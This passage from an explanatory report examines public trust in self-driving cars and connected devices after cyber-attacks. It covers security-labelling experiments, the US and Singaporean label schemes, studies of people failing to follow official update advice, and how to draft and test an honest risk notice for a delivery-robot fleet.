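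Knowing more doesn't affect everyone in the same way. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,062 people in four countries, in which those who knew more about cybersecurity and self-driving cars saw security as a more important barrier, while those with more general education saw it as less important. In a 2021 Pittsburgh city survey of more than 1,200 pedestrians and cyclists, familiarity went with more confidence. Bedekar (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, found that car owners who were extremely familiar with the technology gave self-driving cars an average safety score of 4.0 out of 5, compared with 2.8 among those not at all familiar with it. But people who already like the technology may read more about it, so the survey can't show that information made anyone more confident.

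### Showing people an attack

Experiments can separate these explanations by varying what people learn. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues randomly assigned each participant a review that gave a self-driving car 0.8, 3.0 or 4.8 stars out of 5 for security. They then showed participants an animated ride in the car, which ended with a dashboard malfunction. The researchers explained that this was a cyber-attack and described either a good or a bad response by the company, also chosen at random.

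These were the average scores in the first UK experiment, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Before the ride | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the attacked car | 80 | 34 |
| Trust in its manufacturer | 70 | 33 |
| Trust in self-driving cars generally | 37 | 41 |
| Intention to use any self-driving car | 50 | 43 |

Participants lost most of their trust in the attacked car, but their trust in self-driving cars in general rose slightly, and their intention to use one fell by only seven points. This fits poorly with UNSW's *One cyberattack could kill trust in autonomous vehicles* (2025), which says that most people tested would never get into a self-driving car again after a hack. The results don't rule this out, since an average can hide many firm refusals, but reactions to an imagined attack are weak evidence that people would never ride again.

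Trust in the attacked car ended at about 44 when the company responded well and 25 when it responded badly. A bad response also made people less willing to use other companies' cars, in this experiment and in the later ones in the UK and Japan, which had 155 people each.

The security rating mattered less. In the first experiment, it didn't affect trust in the car. Once participants had the definition, a low rating reduced their initial trust, but a high rating produced no more trust than a medium one. A manufacturer might therefore gain little from advertising excellent rather than adequate security.

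All participants saw an attack, so the experiment had no comparison group to show how their answers would have changed after an ordinary ride. *Risk Perception of Autonomous Driving, Policy Acceptance*, a registered plan for another experiment, includes such a group. Two groups of 1,000 people would receive different information about the risks of self-driving cars and be compared with 1,000 others.

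The lasting effect is also uncertain. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues cite a 2024 simulator study in which trust recovered only partly after an attack, even though the car was working properly again. But a simulator session can't show whether someone would take a robotaxi a month later.

### What people say and what they do

People's behaviour gives a different impression from the surveys. By June 2026, years after the Jeep demonstration made car hacking famous, Waymo's cars had driven more than 271 million miles without a human driver. Many people ride despite any worries they have. However, these riders chose the service, and the mileage doesn't show how many others avoided it.

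A better test would track ride requests after a widely reported attack. If requests fell by 8 per cent in the affected city and by 3 per cent in similar cities, the attack would account for roughly 5 percentage points of the fall. Researchers should count requests rather than completed rides, because a company may take cars off the road after an attack, which would reduce completed rides even if nobody was afraid.

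*Risk knowledge and concern as influences of purchase intention* (2020) starts from the same apparent anomaly in connected household devices, where demand keeps growing despite press reports of security incidents. Its model of what people intend to buy includes both how cool and how risky they think a device is. Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2024) note that people say they care about security and would pay more for it, but that it is unclear how much this affects what they buy.

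### Why buyers can't judge security

A shopper can check a vacuum's noise and battery life, but nothing on the box would have shown that a certificate from one Shark vacuum could control others. Even an expert would have had to examine the cloud service to find this out. *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* (Johnson, Blythe and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of the online materials for 270 connected devices, which found little that would help a buyer compare their security.

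When buyers can't tell secure products from insecure ones, the secure ones can disappear from the market. Suppose a secure vacuum is worth £220 to a buyer and an insecure one £180, and half the vacuums on sale are of each kind. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay about £200. If the secure vacuum costs £210 to make and sell, its manufacturer loses £10 on each one and will either cut the security or stop selling it. The buyer ends up with an insecure vacuum, despite being willing to pay up to £220 for one they knew was secure.

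A reliable label would solve this part of the problem by letting the secure manufacturer charge £220. But attackers often use hijacked devices against somebody else, and Vetrivel and colleagues explain that buyers may undervalue security because third parties suffer much of the harm. Even a well-informed customer could choose a cheap delivery service whose robots endanger pedestrians, so labels can't replace legal minimum standards.

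### How labels change choices

Johnson and colleagues ran the most detailed test of how labels affect choices, with 2,918 people in the UK. Each participant made 20 imaginary shopping decisions about security cameras, smart TVs, thermostats and wearables. Each time, they could choose one of three products or none. The products differed in price, functions and whether they carried a security label.

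Each participant saw one of seven labels. Some gave a grade, as energy labels do, and one was a seal of approval. The others stated facts, including how long the manufacturer would supply security updates and whether it shared personal data.

The researchers reported the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means that the label made no difference, and a higher ratio means that it made people more likely to choose the product. The third column converts each ratio into the chance of choosing a labelled product over an identical one without a label, if those were the only two options:

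| Label | Odds ratio | Chance of choosing the labelled product | Participants' estimate of the chance that it can be hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade A | 3.56 | 78% | 43% |
| Grade D | 2.22 | 69% | 58% |
| Grade G (the worst) | 0.84 | 46% | 63% |
| Seal of approval | 3.09 | 76% | 44% |
| Long support, no data sharing | 5.21 | 84% | 51% |
| The same, with a security icon | 5.46 | 85% | 49% |
| Short support, data sharing | 2.09 | 68% | 55% |

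Premium functions had an odds ratio of 11.8, so they usually mattered more than security. But for every device except the TV, people would pay about as much extra for either of the two best factual labels as for premium functions. For a security camera, they would pay about £48 extra for premium functions.

The last row is worrying because a label that disclosed short support and data sharing still made people more likely to choose the product. They may have reasoned, perhaps sensibly, that a manufacturer without a label had something worse to hide, or they may have taken any label as a good sign. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because nobody compared a good label with a bad one side by side.

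Johnson and colleagues conclude that the labels didn't create a false sense of security, since even the most reassuring ones left people thinking there was more than a 40 per cent chance that the device could be hacked. This is good evidence that people don't read a label as a guarantee, but it doesn't show whether they would be less careful with a labelled device once it was in their home.

People also don't always act on warnings they understand. *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception* (Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, 2021) tested individual label statements on 1,371 people from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants generally recognised the statements that meant more risk, such as one saying the manufacturer would sell their data. But their view of the risk didn't always match their willingness to buy, sometimes because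 a safer option seemed inconvenient.

Hypothetical choices involve no real money, so people may overstate what they would pay. For *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023), Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues gave 180 participants a financial reason to answer truthfully, and the participants were still willing to pay more for better protection. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) also found that people would pay for a privacy label, on average close to the theoretically best amount. But that label guaranteed that no data would leak, and no one could honestly guarantee that for a connected robot.

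*Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels* (Caven, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested four label designs on 500 people. Participants at first expected the more detailed labels to help them most, but after comparing products they preferred designs that took less effort to read.

### The US and Singaporean labels

Products that meet the requirements of the US Cyber Trust Mark will carry a simple mark and a QR code that links to details such as how long the manufacturer promises support and how to set up the device safely. If few shoppers scan the code, most will see only a seal of approval, which had less effect in the British experiment than good factual labels did.

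Shoppers can't use the Cyber Trust Mark yet. In October 2026, a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the programme, hoped labelled products would reach them within a year (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*). The agency is still deciding on the label's design and placement, and how to monitor products after sale (Geller, 2026, *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*).

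Under an FCC proposal, manufacturers would have to renew each Cyber Trust Mark certification every three years. The agency may check baby monitors, home cameras and children's products more often, and is accepting comments until 23 December (*FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products*, 2026). Checks between renewals matter as much as the first test, because a manufacturer that stopped fixing flaws a month after a renewal could otherwise keep the mark for almost three more years.

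The programme is also voluntary. Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023) quotes Pardis Emami-Naeini, who led the label studies, recommending a mandatory label because companies that fear bad publicity could opt out. The British results support her recommendation, because even a bad label can attract buyers when some products have none. If every product had to carry a label, buyers could compare good labels with bad ones.

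Singapore's scheme, which began in 2020, has four levels instead of a single mark. Levels give manufacturers a reason to do more than the minimum, but only if shoppers know that higher levels exist. Printing "level 1 of 4" instead of a single star would make this clear.

### Why good advice can fail at home

A government campaign can persuade people to look after their devices without making them able to do it. *Am I Just Dumb?* (van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 28 people in the Netherlands tried to follow common official advice to change the default password and check for updates. Each person tried both tasks on three of six best-selling devices, which included a camera, a printer and a smart speaker, for a total of 84 attempts at each task.

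The advice described a simple, publicly known password supplied with the device, but the researchers could find no such password on any of the six devices. No participant concluded that the advice might not apply. In 50 attempts, participants instead reached the password for their online account, and in 49 of those they believed they had followed the advice.

Updates were a fairer test, because all six devices had a way to check for them:

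| Result of trying to update | Attempts | Participant believed it had worked |
|---|---|---|
| Found the status of the device's own software | 38 | 35 |
| Updated only the phone app | 19 | 19 |
| Found no update | 27 | 0 |

Participants believed they had followed the update advice 54 times, but they were wrong 19 of those times. Many didn't know that "firmware" meant the device's own software, and the advice never used the word. Participants who looked for help in manuals, apps or web searches often couldn't find out how to get to the setting. But when a device started updating by itself or showed that it updated automatically, participants always got the right result.

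The participants were mostly well educated, and researchers had asked them to try, so people at home would probably do worse. If a campaign persuaded 20 per cent of owners to check for updates, and 45 per cent of those reached the right screen, as in the study, only 9 per cent of all owners would get that far. Automatic updates could reach almost every online device without a campaign. Public advice is therefore most useful for things a manufacturer can't do for the owner, such as replacing a device when support ends.

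### Deterrence, demand and false comfort

One argument against publicising risks is that warnings may drive people away from safer technology. Suppose a robotaxi fleet would drive 100 million miles a year, and warnings cut its use by 14 per cent, as much as intentions fell in the first UK experiment. If those passengers drove themselves instead, Waymo's crash rates imply about 43 more crashes with injuries each year. This would be a serious harm, but the estimate is probably too high, because participants in the experiment watched an attack, which is more alarming than reading a warning, and some people would take a bus instead of driving.

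Keeping quiet about the risks also removes a manufacturer's reason to pay for protection that buyers can't see. If an attack happens, people will learn of the risk anyway and may feel that the company misled them. In the first UK experiment, intentions to use a self-driving car were lowest, at 26 out of 100, among people who had read that the attacked car had excellent security and then learned of a bad response to the attack. The differences between groups weren't large enough to establish that the high rating caused this, but the result is still a reason not to promise too much.

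The evidence that information creates demand for secure products is stronger, because several experiments with different designs had similar results. But almost all of it comes from choices that researchers set up with the label in plain view, and buyers in a shop may not look at the label.

A false sense of security is the most immediate problem for household devices, because researchers have seen people leave a settings screen believing they had secured a device when they hadn't. Official advice can cause this as easily as advertising can. The remedy is to tell people something they can check, such as the date support ends, and to leave out instructions that don't fit the device.

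Trust is a poor goal for communicating risks to the public, because a company can gain it without making its devices safer. People should trust a secure device more than an insecure one, so a notice that raises trust in both equally has failed.

### An honest notice for the fleet

The delivery company has two audiences. Customers can decide whether to order, and have time to read. Pedestrians can't choose whether a robot passes them, so they mainly need to know what to do if something goes wrong. The notice on the robot could be short:

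> This robot drives itself. If it is in your way or behaving oddly, press the red button. It will pause, and you can talk to a person.

The notice printed on the robot should also give a telephone number, the robot's number and the company's web address. A QR code alone would be a mistake, because somebody could stick a false one over it. The city should publish the same contact details so that people can check the ones on the robot.

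The app has room for the risks, and should describe them without the word "cyber". The company will be tempted to make claims that are more comforting than accurate:

| Tempting claim | What is wrong with it | Honest version |
|---|---|---|
| "Our robots can't be hacked." | Nobody can promise this. | "An attacker could interfere with a robot. We limit its speed, and a separate safety system is designed to stop it before it hits someone. Neither is perfect." |
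| "Our operators watch every robot." | Each operator has 50. | "An operator can see and stop this robot, but nobody watches it all the time." |
| "No robot has ever been hacked." | Some attacks leave no trace. | "We have found no attack on a robot's controls since we began in 2024. We publish any that we find." |
| "Independently certified." | The test may be old. | "Outside testers last checked the robots in March 2026. The manufacturer will supply security updates until 2031." |

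The dates are invented, and the company would have to keep the real ones current. The company should also state in the app what the cameras and microphone record, how long it keeps the recordings and who else receives them.

Customers need only a few instructions. They should never share the code that opens the delivery robot's lid, and they should reject any address change they didn't request. The company shouldn't ask them to check the robot's software, because they can't.

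The company should draft a second notice before any attack happens, with spaces for what the attackers reached, what it has stopped, what it doesn't know yet and when it will report again. If it doesn't know whether anyone copied the camera recordings, it should say so in the notice. People would be less likely to believe the next notice if reassurance in this one turned out to be false.

### Finding out whether it worked

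The company should show the notice to a random half of its customers at first, then compare what the two groups understand and do. Counting how many people opened the notice would show almost nothing about its effect. Suppose 40 per cent of customers who weren't shown the notice know what the red button does, compared with 50 per cent of those who were. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on that ten-point difference would be about four points either way, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

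Behaviour is a better test than knowledge. The company could ask for volunteers who agree to occasional trials, and send them a mixture of genuine and false requests to approve a new address:

| | Without the notice | With a good notice | With an alarming notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a false request | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Reject a genuine request | 2% | 3% | 20% |

In this invented example, the alarming notice prevents slightly more mistakes but makes people suspicious of everything, so many dinners would go undelivered. It would have ranked first in a trial that used only false requests.

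For pedestrians, the company could put the notice on robots in randomly chosen districts, then have a few robots stop in awkward but safe places and time how long it takes somebody to press the button. It should also count needless presses. These already kept eight of the 40 operators busy at three a day per robot, and if the notice doubled them, they would occupy about 17.

The effect on orders is harder to measure. If 80 per cent of customers normally order again within a month, the company would need about 25,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a drop of one percentage point. If a smaller trial found no difference, the notice might still have affected adoption.

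The company should also decide before the trial what would count as success. If customers understand the risk correctly and some of them stop ordering, the notice has worked, even though the company has lost money. The city would be a better judge of the trial than the company, which has a reason to prefer whichever wording sells the most deliveries.
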